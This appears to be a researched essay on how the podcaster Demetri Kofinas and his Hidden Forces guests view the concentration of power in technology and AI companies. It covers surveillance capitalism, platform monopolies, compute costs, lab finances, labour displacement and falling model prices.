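# Demetri Kofinas on AI and the concentration of power in technology companies

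## Who is Demetri Kofinas, and what did he fear from technology companies before 2023?

Demetri Kofinas is a financial analyst and media entrepreneur who hosts Hidden Forces, a long-form interview podcast about markets, geopolitics, technology and culture. He founded it in 2017, according to *Demetri Kofinas*, his profile on Circle, the site where his paying members meet. Since 2023 he and his guests have often discussed who will hold power over artificial intelligence, and whether a few technology companies will. They worry about concentration of power, in which a few people or firms can decide matters that affect many others, who have little means to refuse or replace them. Kofinas voiced the same worry about search engines, social networks and the security state in the show's first years, well before ChatGPT.

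He came to the subject through finance and broadcasting. According to his biography at the Institute for New Economic Thinking, INET's *Demetri Kofinas*, he graduated from New York University in 2004 and worked briefly in financial services. He then co-founded a video game company, designed applications for cable television, hosted a radio programme and created Capital Account, an international finance news show. He has also advised blockchain companies on how attackers might break their systems, and hedge funds and venture capital firms on how to invest in blockchain. His paying members today include portfolio managers, policymakers and executives, according to Circle's *Hidden Forces*. Such listeners have a financial as well as a political interest in which companies will dominate AI.

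Episodes of Hidden Forces usually have a free first hour and a second hour for subscribers, who also get transcripts and written briefings called Intelligence Reports. This makes Kofinas's opinions hard to determine. In Episode 335, for example, he and the podcaster Marshall Kosloff discussed foreign policy in the free hour and AI regulation in the second, according to the show's summary. The free written material is mostly these episode summaries, which cover the topics and the guest's thesis but seldom Kofinas's own view. A guest's thesis is not evidence of what Kofinas believes, since an interviewer can draw out an argument without accepting it. His monologues are much better evidence. The introductions to his early episodes fall somewhere between the two. Kofinas, who also edits the show, wrote them himself, but he wrote them to set up a guest's book, and they favor the guest's view.

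A platform is a digital service that people and businesses must go through to reach one another, such as a search engine, an app store or a social network. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training and running those models takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Much of it belongs to the hyperscalers, companies that own data centres on the largest scale and rent out access to them, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Distribution is control of the channels through which a product reaches its users, such as operating systems, browsers and cloud contracts. Google operates in all of these areas, which helps explain why arguments about AI and power so often become arguments about companies that were already large.

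### The 2017 monologue

In late 2017 Kofinas recorded an episode without a guest, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (Kofinas, 2017), in which he described where he thought the forces he had covered that year were leading. He took the title from the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against industrial technology, and read passages from it. He also read from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might escape human control. He played clips of Barack Obama, Apple's Tim Cook and JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon, and considered how power, privacy and control bear on new technology. He asked what the goal of the machine is and what people want from their technologies.

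Joy's essay quotes a long passage from Kaczynski about a world in which machines do everything better than people. In one version, people let the machines make the decisions and come to depend on them so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. In the other, people keep control of the machines, but a tiny elite controls the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's work. This second version is close to the fear about AI companies that Kofinas's later guests would argue over. The show's summary does not identify the passages Kofinas read, so we don't know whether this was one of them.

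The monologue also discussed what the show calls the "power process", a term from Kaczynski. He held that people need to have goals, make a real effort towards them and reach at least some of them, and that most people need some autonomy in doing so. He thought industrial society meets physical needs with too little effort and puts too much else beyond the individual's influence. Power in this sense is a person's control over their own life, which differs from a company's control of a market. A person might feel helpless even in an economy of small competing firms. It is unclear how much of Kaczynski's idea Kofinas accepts, but both senses of power appear throughout his early episodes, and he rarely separates them.

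Kofinas replayed the monologue in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, because preparing to interview the film director Alex Lee Moyer had led him back to it. The text published with the replay, *Machine Intelligence, Humanity, & the Will to Power*, calls the monologue more relevant than it had been in 2017. "Nothing short of our humanity is at stake," he wrote, and he listed the threats as total war, "the creeping security state and surveillance capitalism", and a spreading apathy and nihilism. He did not list AI companies. He told listeners that their activism would be decisive even though they might not run Google or the Federal Communications Commission, whereas Kaczynski thought the industrial system was beyond reform.

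### Surveillance capitalism, step by step

The phrase "surveillance capitalism" comes from Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, who was Kofinas's guest in February 2019, just after her book on the subject came out. She uses it for a business logic in which companies turn records of people's behaviour into predictions, sell those predictions, and so gain by steering behaviour.

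The process starts when people use a search engine and the company logs what they type and click. The company uses some of the data to improve the service, and Zuboff calls the rest behavioural surplus. In *'The goal is to automate us'*, an interview with Naughton (2019), she dates its discovery to around 2001, when the dotcom bust led investors to press Google for revenue. Google's leaders dropped their declared dislike of advertising and used the logs to predict which advertisements people would click. Revenue rose by 3,590% between 2001 and the company's stock market debut in 2004.

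Google sells predictions rather than the logs themselves, Zuboff argues in *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, a chapter of the book, which is how its executives can say that the company does not sell personal data. The closer a prediction comes to certainty, the less risk the buyer takes. Advertisers were the first buyers, but anyone with a stake in other people's behaviour could become one. In *High tech is watching you* (2019), Zuboff gave the Harvard Gazette the example of a ProPublica report that breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea secretly sent usage data to health insurers, who could use it to justify paying less.

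Zuboff (2020) argues that competition eventually drives firms to steer people's behaviour. Firms first learned that more data made better predictions. They then learned that more varied data improved those predictions further, so they followed people away from the screen and recorded their faces, their voices and their searches for parking. Finally, they found that the most predictive data come from intervening, since the surest way to know what people will do is to get them to do it. Her examples in the Naughton interview are Facebook's experiments on whether moods spread through its news feed, and Pokémon Go, a phone game that sent players to real places.

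Zuboff's complaint goes beyond privacy. She asks who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides, and her answer each time is the companies. She also describes the state's role. She told the Harvard Gazette that Congress was discussing privacy bills in 2001, some of which might have outlawed the new practices. She said the attacks of 11 September turned Washington's attention to security within hours, and intelligence agencies became more inclined to nurture commercial surveillance than to limit it. Kofinas could draw on this history when he paired the security state with surveillance capitalism in 2022.

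The theory is weakest in its last step, because Google's revenue is good evidence that predictions sell but much weaker evidence that companies can steer people at will. In *Wie man den Überwachungskapitalismus zerstört*, the German edition of *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, Cory Doctorow argues that the practice spread because of unchecked monopoly, not skill at manipulation. If he is right, the obvious response is to break up the monopolies. Zuboff wants laws that go beyond antitrust, because a broken-up Google could leave several smaller firms in the same trade.

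Zuboff also disagrees with Kaczynski, whose writing Kofinas had been reading aloud little more than a year earlier. Kaczynski blamed technology itself, while Zuboff blames a way of making money and says it is easy to imagine digital technology without it. Kofinas drew on both, and nothing he published in these years settles which of them he thinks is right. The difference matters for AI because new owners or rules could change the outcome if Zuboff is right, but not if Kaczynski is.

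### The ships

Kofinas opened the Zuboff episode by comparing surveillance capitalism to the arrival of European conquerors in the Americas. The native peoples could not name what was coming, he says, and so they welcomed "agents of their own annihilation". His introduction, printed in Hidden Forces' *Surveillance Capitalism in the Age of the Unprecedented*, gives two examples. The first is a native account, later written down by a Moravian missionary, of Henry Hudson's ship reaching what is now New York in 1609. In it, fishermen see something enormous floating towards them and the chiefs conclude that it carries the Supreme Being. The second is the report of Montezuma's messenger, who described Spanish ships as towers or small mountains on the waves.

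Zuboff made the comparison first. She told Naughton that the public had been as unprepared as the peoples of the Caribbean were for the Spaniards. But Kofinas emphasizes what the victims failed to see, while Zuboff emphasizes that the conquerors declared the islands theirs, much as Google declared private experience free to take.

For years people judged Google as a search engine, and a good one, because they had no other category for it. Zuboff adds that Google hid its methods because it understood from the start that users were unlikely to agree to them. People can hardly object to a practice they have neither seen nor heard described, so her first remedy is to name it.

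The full native account complicates Kofinas's use of it, because the people in it misidentified the ship but were still wary. In the version reprinted in History Matters' *The Dutch Arrive on Manhattan Island*, the fishermen decide to warn everyone and "put them on their guard", and runners go out to fetch the warriors. Both details are missing from the passage as Kofinas quotes it. The chiefs deliberate, and many people want to run for the woods, but others persuade them to stay for fear of giving offence. When the visitors offer a cup of drink, it passes round the circle untouched until one warrior empties it, reasoning that one man's death is better than a nation's.

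They lost their land later, and by agreement. The newcomers asked for as much ground as a bullock's hide would cover, then cut the hide into a thin rope and encircled a large tract with it. The hosts saw the trick but let it pass because they had enough land. The newcomers kept asking for more over the years, until the hosts believed the whites would soon want all their country. The story may not be a literal record of events. Hidden Literacies points out that it resembles the ancient legend of Dido's founding of Carthage, though traditions from Java, Taiwan and South Africa also describe Dutch colonists using the same trick. Still, it is the account Kofinas chose, and the hide illustrates how people deal with technology companies better than the ship does. Users accept terms that look minor, notice later how much those terms cover, and decide each time that the matter is not worth a fight.

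The comparison fits Mexico no better. *The Tradition of the Apotheosis in Early Spanish America* attributes the Spanish victories to disease, to divisions among native peoples and especially to the native allies, such as the Tlaxcalans, who fought beside the Spaniards. Platforms also have partners who know what they are joining, such as the advertisers and shops that profit from them.

Kofinas also implies intent when he calls the ships' crews conquerors, pillagers and looters. By Zuboff's own account, Google was a young company in financial trouble that found its method by trial and error. It concealed what it was doing, but that does not show it planned a conquest, and if competition pushed Google into the practice, it would push a successor too. On consent, Zuboff grants that many people who dislike the arrangement cannot leave it, because they now deal with doctors and the tax office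 through the same channels. Giving the arrangement a name will not change that.

### Behaviour and monopoly

The same month, Kofinas spoke to the writer Cal Newport about *Digital Minimalism*, a book on using technology less. His introduction, published by Hidden Forces, begins with Henry David Thoreau, who measured the cost of a thing by the amount of life a person gives up for it. Kofinas says people today have lost control of that calculation to "a new technocracy", which governs their biology through platforms engineered for "addiction, supervision, and control". This repeats the argument about the power process, with companies in the role Kaczynski gave to industrial society. Kofinas overstates the point, because a book advising people to weigh costs would be no use to them if they had really lost the ability to do so.

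Later in 2019 he turned to market power, with the Financial Times columnist Rana Foroohar as his guest. The introduction to Hidden Forces' *How Big Tech and Finance Betrayed Us and What We Can Do* compares the consolidation of internet companies with the American monopolies of the late nineteenth century. John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil paid the railroads less than other refiners did to ship its oil, and it also collected a rebate on every barrel its competitors shipped. Rivals therefore paid Rockefeller more as they sold more oil, and independent refiners had to sell out to him. Standard Oil could do this because it controlled the route to the customer, without needing to manipulate anyone's mind, and this kind of control over distribution is the kind that matters for AI. Later guests developed the idea in the thesis of technofeudalism and in Tim Wu's account of platforms.

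Kofinas has a stronger case on Foroohar's subject than he had with the ships, because courts can examine rebates and shipping rates, and legislatures can forbid them. Yet the remedy he offers in the introduction is education. He argues that people must learn what has gone wrong and how to start fixing it, with help from writers like Foroohar and Zuboff, just as the journalist Ida Tarbell's investigation of Standard Oil once helped the public.

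### Machine intelligence before ChatGPT

Kofinas's account included machine intelligence from the beginning. The subtitle of the 2017 monologue mentions it, and before the 2022 replay he had also interviewed Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the computer scientist Dan Huttenlocher about their book on AI. In Zuboff's theory, machine intelligence is the "means of production" that turns behavioural data into predictions. She already counted dominance of machine intelligence among the sources of the companies' power, and she remarked on how few people they employed relative to their computing resources.

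But the machine in that theory works out of sight, for advertisers. People opened ChatGPT on purpose and often paid for it, and it wrote, advised and programmed for them. The company behind it had no search engine or social network and had trained its models largely on text from the public web, so private behavioural records were not the barrier to entry that Zuboff's account would suggest. Compute was a much higher barrier, but Kofinas does not mention it in his introductions from 2019. He also does not discuss in them what happens when the machine does the work itself. Zuboff's companies need people because human behaviour is their raw material, whereas the elite in the passage that Joy took from Kaczynski can do without them.

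## How do a few companies gain power from AI, in the conversations he has hosted?

Since the release of ChatGPT, Kofinas's guests have said far more about AI and power than he has. When he himself talks about powerful technology companies, he usually means social media. The Denver radio station KOA interviewed him about AI in June 2024, but its web page for the interview, *Demetri Kofinas of Hidden Forces Podcast on AI and Hyperbaric Chambers*, contains only the host's praise for his podcast. Episode 401, from early 2025, is his appearance on the podcast of Grant Williams, who co-hosts some episodes of Hidden Forces. According to Hidden Forces' summary, *Navigating the Fourth Turning* (2025), they discussed how political power, technology and moral decline are undoing the social order, and Kofinas stressed the media's role in shaping a society's shared stories. The summary mentions neither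 AI nor any technology company.

He was more explicit in May 2025 on an investment podcast, Top Traders Unplugged (2025), where he called social media and technology platforms "maybe the single most important thing" in the breakdown of public life. He argued that a society needs a common story to act together, and that the platforms have fragmented public communication. He raised the objection that the age of three American broadcast networks was unusual and that information had often been decentralized before, but replied that society used to be decentralized too, and had no nuclear weapons.

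The one AI product he discussed was Meta's "digital companions", chatbots that a newspaper had found would talk about sex with children. He took this as a sign of moral decay and an argument for regulation, which he said companies like Meta need "because they amass so much power". He expected somebody to take control of the platforms in any case, either in the public interest or in the interest of "a cabal of actors", and thought the United States was heading for rule "to the benefit of a few over the benefit of the many". His worries about concentration of power in these remarks were about platforms and government, and he did not mention frontier labs.

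Kofinas thinks that the platforms are too powerful and that public communication is too fragmented. Breaking up a platform might reduce that power but fragment communication further.

Later in the conversation, while talking about governments, he said that libertarianism took hold in America because the frontier gave people "an exit valve", and that nobody finds libertarianism in a prison. Similarly, an AI company's power over its customers depends largely on how hard it would be for them to leave.

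### The first AI episodes

The AI episodes of 2023 and early 2024 were mostly about other dangers. In April 2023 Kofinas spoke to John Borthwick, who runs the technology investor Betaworks. They had first discussed AI on the show in 2017 and returned to it because of ChatGPT's rapid adoption, according to Hidden Forces' *How to Think About the Current Moment in A.I.* (2023). The Hidden Forces episode list shows that early in 2024 he had guests on transhumanism, the race for AI supremacy and what myths can teach about AI. The last guest, the mythologist Joshua Schrei, argued that AI gives people the powers of sorcerers without the training to use them responsibly, according to the Hidden Forces summary. That February Kofinas also discussed the American surveillance state in a separate episode with the journalist Byron Tau.

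The October 2023 episode with Mustafa Suleyman is the most relevant to power. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI lab, and was then running Inflection, a newer AI company. Hidden Forces' *Artificial Intelligence and the Containment Problem* describes a conversation about how to keep AI and synthetic biology from spreading out of control, with engineered pandemics, totalitarianism and anarchy among the possible results.

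Worries about containment and concentration are nearly opposite. Someone who fears that too many people will have dangerous AI will want only a few companies to build it, under close supervision, while someone who fears those companies will want more people to have it. Suleyman's worry about totalitarianism shows that he saw some of the danger of concentration, but a rule that limited the technology to a few companies would benefit those that already have it.

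### Capital and compute

In May 2025, Kofinas interviewed the journalist Karen Hao about her book on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They discussed how OpenAI changed from an idealistic nonprofit into one of the world's most valuable private companies, according to Hidden Forces' *Empire of AI*. The summary refers to unresolved questions about "the private concentration of power".

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, but the compute for training ever larger models cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take investment. Microsoft put in $1 billion. OpenAI trained its models in Microsoft's data centres, so it depended on Microsoft for both funding and computing power.

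In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which still had legal control, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him, nearly all the staff threatened to follow, and he was back within days. The board had the right to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the organisation without the staff, who could leave for Microsoft. This is good evidence that a charitable legal form is a weak restraint on a company that needs so much capital. It is weaker evidence of Microsoft's power, because the offer would have mattered little if the staff had wanted to stay.

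More broadly, Hao likens the aims, methods and power of AI companies to those of nineteenth-century colonial empires, according to New Books Network's *Karen Hao, "Empire of AI"*. The Zuboff episode also made a colonial comparison. In Hao's view, AI companies concentrate wealth, exploit resources and present the interests of particular groups as everyone's. Those resources include data, since companies train models on text and pictures mostly without asking the people who made them, much as the companies Zuboff describes took records of people's behaviour.

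The comparison to empires fits what the companies take better than how they rule, because empires used force and OpenAI's users chose to sign up. Hao's most specific point is about knowledge. In Analyse Asia's *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao*, she says that most AI researchers now work for the industry or take some of its money, and she compares this to fossil fuel companies paying most climate scientists. If she is right, the public has few independent experts who can check the companies' claims. Industry money does not silence everyone, though. Geoffrey Hinton spent a decade at Google and is now one of the best-known people warning about AI.

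Hao also thinks the companies and the American government are rivals as well as partners. In The Nerd Reich's *AI Empire and Tech's Quest for Power*, she describes a "tenuous alliance" in which each tries to use the other and come out on top. In 2022, Kofinas had paired the security state with surveillance capitalism as if they were on the same side. By November 2026, he and the investment researcher Chase Taylor were discussing a contest between parts of the national security state and a White House allied with Silicon Valley, according to Hidden Forces. This is closer to Hao's view. They also discussed the chipmaker Nvidia's role in undermining American export controls on China.

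Compute gives its owners power because it is scarce. When chips and electricity are short, whoever has them decides who gets to build. In October 2026 Kofinas and Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times discussed why processors and electricity have become the industry's main bottlenecks, and why the hyperscalers start from a stronger position than the companies of the internet boom did. They also talked about local opposition to new data centres. That opposition restrains the hyperscalers but also makes their existing data centres more valuable. The summary includes no figures for how much compute each company owns or what it spends, so it is better evidence of how compute gives companies power than of how much power it gives them.

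### Competition that defeats good intentions

In March 2026, Kofinas's guest was Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Suleyman and Shane Legg. Hassabis had hoped to avoid an AI race. Hidden Forces' *The God Machine* describes this hope as a "singleton" scenario, in which a single safety-minded lab would develop artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, for the benefit of all humanity. The release of ChatGPT ended what was left of that hope. Unsupervised Learning's *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer* says that Hassabis tried to prevent the race and became one of its main figures.

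A lab that slows down to test its models loses customers to one that doesn't. It then finds it harder to raise money for the next round of compute, and its best researchers may leave for the lab that is ahead. Each lab might prefer that everyone slow down, but none gains by slowing down alone. Zuboff described the same pressure among advertising companies.

Mallaby and Kofinas discussed whether the leaders' personalities and values matter under this much pressure. The summary doesn't give their answer, but it does say that commercial and geopolitical demands have made it nearly impossible to slow down. Hassabis's career suggests that a leader's judgement can affect who gets ahead. He was sceptical of language models at first, and a lab with a different leader might have pursued them sooner. Cases in which a leader's values slowed everyone are much harder to find.

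A singleton would also have been the greatest concentration of power imaginable, however good its intentions. OpenAI's founders started their lab partly because they feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, would control AI alone, and the new lab helped start the race. People who regret the loss of a singleton therefore want something different from people who fear concentration, even when both criticise the same companies.

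Competition has not spread power very widely either. Two idealistic labs, DeepMind and OpenAI, came to rely on hyperscalers when DeepMind sold itself to Google and OpenAI turned to Microsoft. When a handful of companies compete, the public can have little say over what they build, and each company can have little freedom to stop.

### Control of access

A company can also gain power by acting as an intermediary between other people. In September 2025 Kofinas spoke to the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff for the Hidden Forces episode *How the Internet Went From Counterculture to Technofeudalism*. Technofeudalism, a term the economist Yanis Varoufakis popularised in a 2023 book, is the thesis that owners of digital platforms now earn more by charging rent for access, as feudal lords did for land, than from profits in competitive markets.

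The thesis depends on the difference between profit and rent. A baker earns a profit by selling better or cheaper bread than the baker next door, and loses it when the neighbour catches up. A lord who owns the only road to the market can collect rent from both bakers, whichever does better, without baking anything. An app store that takes a share of every sale is in the lord's position, as is an online marketplace that charges shops for a good place in its search results.

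AI fits this description only in part. A company that decided which businesses an AI assistant recommends would collect rent in this sense. But AI companies spend enormous sums on new models and data centres because they are afraid of falling behind, which looks a lot like capitalism. Feudal lords did not have to rebuild their land every few years to keep it. The feudal comparison is most convincing where customers cannot leave, and that has to be shown separately.

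Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who worked on competition policy in the White House, makes a similar argument but draws less on medieval history. In February 2026, he and Kofinas discussed platform power as the central form of economic control today. Hidden Forces' *How Big Tech Weaponized the Internet and How to Fix It* describes platforms that capture value instead of creating it, and extends the argument from media to housing and healthcare. A platform can offer good terms at first because it needs users and sellers. Once they are there for each other, it is hard for either group to leave, and the platform can charge more or offer less.

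The summary of Wu's episode does not mention AI, so applying his argument to it is an inference, though a reasonable one if people start to shop, book and bank through AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for them. The hedge fund manager Alap Shah told Kofinas in June 2026 that such agents will cut out existing internet and financial services, according to Hidden Forces. This would hurt some of the platforms Wu criticises, but their customers might end up with a new middleman. Wu has paid attention to AI companies. He reviewed Hao's book for the New York Times and called it "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley", as Hendrix notes in *Decolonizing the Future* (2025).

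Platforms can also let people speak while denying them income from it. In January 2026 Kofinas interviewed Patrick Boyle, a finance professor with more than a million YouTube subscribers. By the show's account, Kofinas invited him after learning that YouTube had cut off his channel's advertising income over its coverage of the financier Jeffrey Epstein. The invitation suggests that Kofinas himself considers the issue important.

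### A small firm and its three suppliers

This example uses invented figures. Six people run a firm that sells an app for finding errors in medical bills. They rent servers from a hyperscaler, pay a frontier lab each time the app uses the lab's model, and sell through an app store. A customer pays $20 a month. The store takes $6 of it, the lab $5 and the hyperscaler $2. The firm spends another $5 on wages and other costs, which leaves $2 in profit.

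| Supplier | What it can raise | What it can refuse | What it can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Rent for servers, fees for moving data elsewhere | Scarce chips, when bigger customers want them | Bill-checking, as a service for its other cloud customers |
| Frontier lab | The price of each use of the model | Its newest model, or any use in healthcare | The whole product, as a feature of its own chatbot |
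| App store | Its commission | A listing, or a good place in search results | The idea, in an app that it promotes first |

If the lab and the hyperscaler both raise their prices by 30%, the firm's costs go up by $2.10 per customer and its profit is gone. To recover the $2.10, it must charge each customer $3 more, because the store also takes 30% of the increase. The store gains 90 cents from a price rise it had no part in. Standard Oil had a cruder version of this arrangement when it collected a rebate on its competitors' barrels.

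The firm can protect itself by leaving a company it depends on, but some are harder to leave than others. It could probably test another lab's model within weeks. Moving its records to another cloud company would take longer. In this example, the app store's owner has the strongest hold on the firm, even though it contributes nothing to the AI. Leaving the store could mean losing most of the firm's customers, since they look for apps where their phones direct them.

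One company can also be several of the firm's suppliers. Google rents out servers, sells access to its Gemini models and runs an app store, so a firm that switched from Gemini to a competitor's model might still pay Google for servers and the app store. Suppliers won't necessarily take advantage of the firm, because they want its business, and a lab with several competitors has good reason to keep prices low. But the firm's owners have to plan around other companies' decisions, and a firm of six people can't negotiate the terms that a big hospital group could.

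### From behaviour to labour

Much of this would be familiar to a reader of Zuboff. AI companies still gather data, and a conversation with a chatbot can reveal more than a search does, because people explain what they want and why. Kofinas has moral concerns about Meta's AI companions, which also give an advertising company a new way to learn about its users. People and businesses also still build their routines around a service and then find it hard to give up.

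The high cost of compute is a new obstacle for technology startups. Google's founders started in a garage, but OpenAI needed a billion dollars from Microsoft years before most people had heard of it.

The replacement of workers is a bigger change. In October 2026 the investor and researcher Paul Kedrosky told Kofinas that AI replaces human labour rather than complementing it. Shah argues that white-collar work will no longer absorb people displaced by automation, as it did in the past, and that labour's share of national income will fall. According to Hidden Forces, Will Manidis, who co-founded a healthcare AI company, told Kofinas in May 2026 that AI wealth is gathering among a few people in a few places.

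Workers would lose bargaining power as well as income. They can bargain because employers need them, and a strike works because it stops production. If software can do the work, a strike would not stop production. The companies Zuboff describes could not do without people, but a company that sells a substitute for labour needs them less, although somebody still has to buy what the machines produce. Shah makes a related point when he calls the AI trade a hidden bet against the American consumer.

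Other guests give reasons for caution. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times and Kofinas discussed evidence that entry-level hiring began to decline before large language models arrived, so AI cannot be the only cause. The economist Manoj Pradhan's contrarian view of AI and inequality draws on the labour economist David Autor, who has argued that AI could let more people do work now reserved for experts. If so, AI might raise some workers' pay.

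Even if Kedrosky and Shah are right about jobs, the gains may not go to the AI companies. An employer who replaces a clerk who earns $60,000 with software saves most of that salary if several labs sell software that is good enough, because competition keeps the price down. A lab can take most of the savings only if the employer has no good alternative.

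## Will the leading AI companies keep their position?

Kofinas's guests disagree about how long customers will lack good alternatives to the leading AI companies. Cory Doctorow and Paul Kedrosky think the AI boom is a bubble. Robert Armstrong thinks the hyperscalers are in a stronger position than the internet companies of the late 1990s were. The three are partly talking about different companies, and a crash that ruined an AI lab might leave the owner of its data centres in business.

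### Whether the labs make money

Doctorow, a writer and digital rights campaigner, recorded his episode in July 2026. According to Hidden Forces' *The AI Enshittification Bubble*, he believes the leading AI companies are structurally unprofitable and depend on a story of runaway growth. He expects them to run out of capital before they deliver the profits their investors are counting on. He and Kofinas compared the AI companies' finances with those of the early web companies, which could serve one more visitor for almost nothing, whereas every chatbot answer uses compute.

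Three months later Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which meant publishing its accounts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Running its models for customers cost $2.4 billion, so Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for that compute. If Doctorow meant that labs lose money on every answer they sell, he was wrong about Anthropic.

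But Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. A lab that cut this spending in a bad year would soon be selling a model that its competitors offered for a fraction of the price, whereas a carmaker that cut research could keep selling its existing cars. Doctorow has a better case if he means that a lab can make a good profit on each model and still have to spend most of it on the next.

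Anthropic has also committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and it must pay for much of that even if its customers use very little. The total is more than fourteen years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. Most customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, though Anthropic now offers them discounts for signing fixed contracts of several years. Anthropic looks able to meet its commitments if its revenue keeps multiplying, but they could ruin the company if revenue levels off.

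Kedrosky's episode discussed how few customers account for the labs' revenue. Hidden Forces describes this concentration as unprecedented but gives no figures. Customers that provide so much of a lab's revenue can demand lower prices, and losing one would leave the lab with a large shortfall. The six-person firm with three suppliers had no such leverage over them.

Kedrosky's other worry is debt. In November 2025 he told Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots that the AI bubble was like every previous bubble rolled into one, with property, technology, exotic financing and talk of government bailouts. By the following March Derek Thompson, who had also expected an enormous bubble, was beginning to doubt it because the labs' revenues were taking off. In The Ringer's *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026), Kedrosky restated his case to Thompson even more firmly. Rising revenue is good evidence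 that people want the product, but it is a weaker answer to Kedrosky's worry, because a company with plenty of customers can still go bankrupt if it borrowed too much.

Chips make the debt riskier because a lender who repossessed an old data centre might find little worth selling inside. Equipment makes up 65 to 70% of a data centre's cost, and it doesn't last. In *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*, an interview by the economist Paul Krugman (2025), Kedrosky compared a data centre full of chips to "a warehouse full of bananas". He thinks that chips in the largest data centres lose value more from physical wear than from the release of better chips, which most people assume is the cause. Companies train models in these data centres by running the chips at full capacity day and night, under constant heat.

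He also told Krugman that companies announce gigantic spending plans partly to scare off competitors. If he is right, easy credit helps the leaders keep their position as well as build their products. They would lose some of that advantage if lenders became cautious.

### Why the hyperscalers may last longer

Armstrong's comparison with the internet era makes sense because Amazon, Microsoft and Google have large profits from older businesses to draw on, while many companies of the late 1990s had no profits. The shortage of chips and electricity also favours these three.

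The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a fuller case for the hyperscalers in 2025. It argued that they win if compute stays scarce, because they control the supply, and also if models become more efficient, because they can deliver more at lower cost and sell it through software that people already use. AI Now thought at the time that there was little demand for AI, so its argument doesn't depend on optimism about the technology.

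In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest that had reportedly taken far less compute to make. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors apparently thought that cheap models would hurt Nvidia, which sells chips, and help companies that already reach many customers. One day's share prices are weak evidence, but they fit AI Now's view that distribution becomes more valuable as models get cheaper.

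Still, cheaper AI helps a cloud company only if people use a lot more of it. If the price of a task falls to a thirteenth of what it was and customers buy ten times as much, they spend 23% less on it. AI Now expects demand to grow faster than efficiency, a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox. Anthropic's revenue suggests that this has happened so far.

The hyperscalers also depend on the labs. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $389.9 billion with Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. If it couldn't pay, they would be left with data centres meant for a customer they no longer had. They would lose a great deal of money, but most of them would still have other businesses to support them.

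Manoj Pradhan, who spoke to Kofinas in May 2026, expects capital to become more expensive. He argues in Hidden Forces' *How Demographics Will Break the Bond Market* that ageing populations push up real interest rates and that building data centres adds to the pressure on public finances. Higher rates do more harm to companies that must borrow than to those that can pay from profits. AI Now gives the example of CoreWeave, a heavily indebted cloud startup that depends almost entirely on business from companies such as Microsoft, with which it is supposed to compete. Higher rates could therefore slow the boom and leave the richest companies with a larger share of it.

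### Last year's model and this year's

The research group Epoch AI has measured how quickly a lab's advantage loses its value. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

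That was an unusually steep fall. Across five tests of mathematics, science and games, the price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original price after a year. Prices drop fastest at the start, by 66% a quarter, and by only 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

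Test scores are an imperfect guide to what useful work costs, and the rate at which prices fall depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites prices falling by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23 on a harder one. A reader of the Epoch article pointed out that investors may also be paying for part of the fall by covering the labs' losses. Anthropic's margin on serving customers suggests that it, at least, isn't selling below the cost of the compute.

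Competing for first place has become much more expensive. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Some of this spending pays for serving customers, but Anthropic put about four-fifths of its share toward research and future models in the first half of 2026.

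Both trends can continue together. Epoch's measure tracks the price of a given ability over time, while the labs are spending to reach abilities that no model has yet. A lab with billions to spend reaches a new ability first and charges for it until others catch up, by which time it needs a newer one. The best open models that run on a consumer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Many people can therefore cheaply use abilities that were new about a year ago, while a handful of companies control the newest ones.

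How much power the newest model brings depends on the job. A shop that uses AI to sort customer complaints can ignore newer models once a cheap one sorts them well enough. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders compete, so a bank with last year's model is at a disadvantage against an attacker with this year's. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was so good at breaking into software that the company held it back from general release, so it could decide which organisations got the tool first. This power over access didn't last long, because five months later a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which anyone could download, was about as good at building complete attacks, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

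### Models that anyone can download

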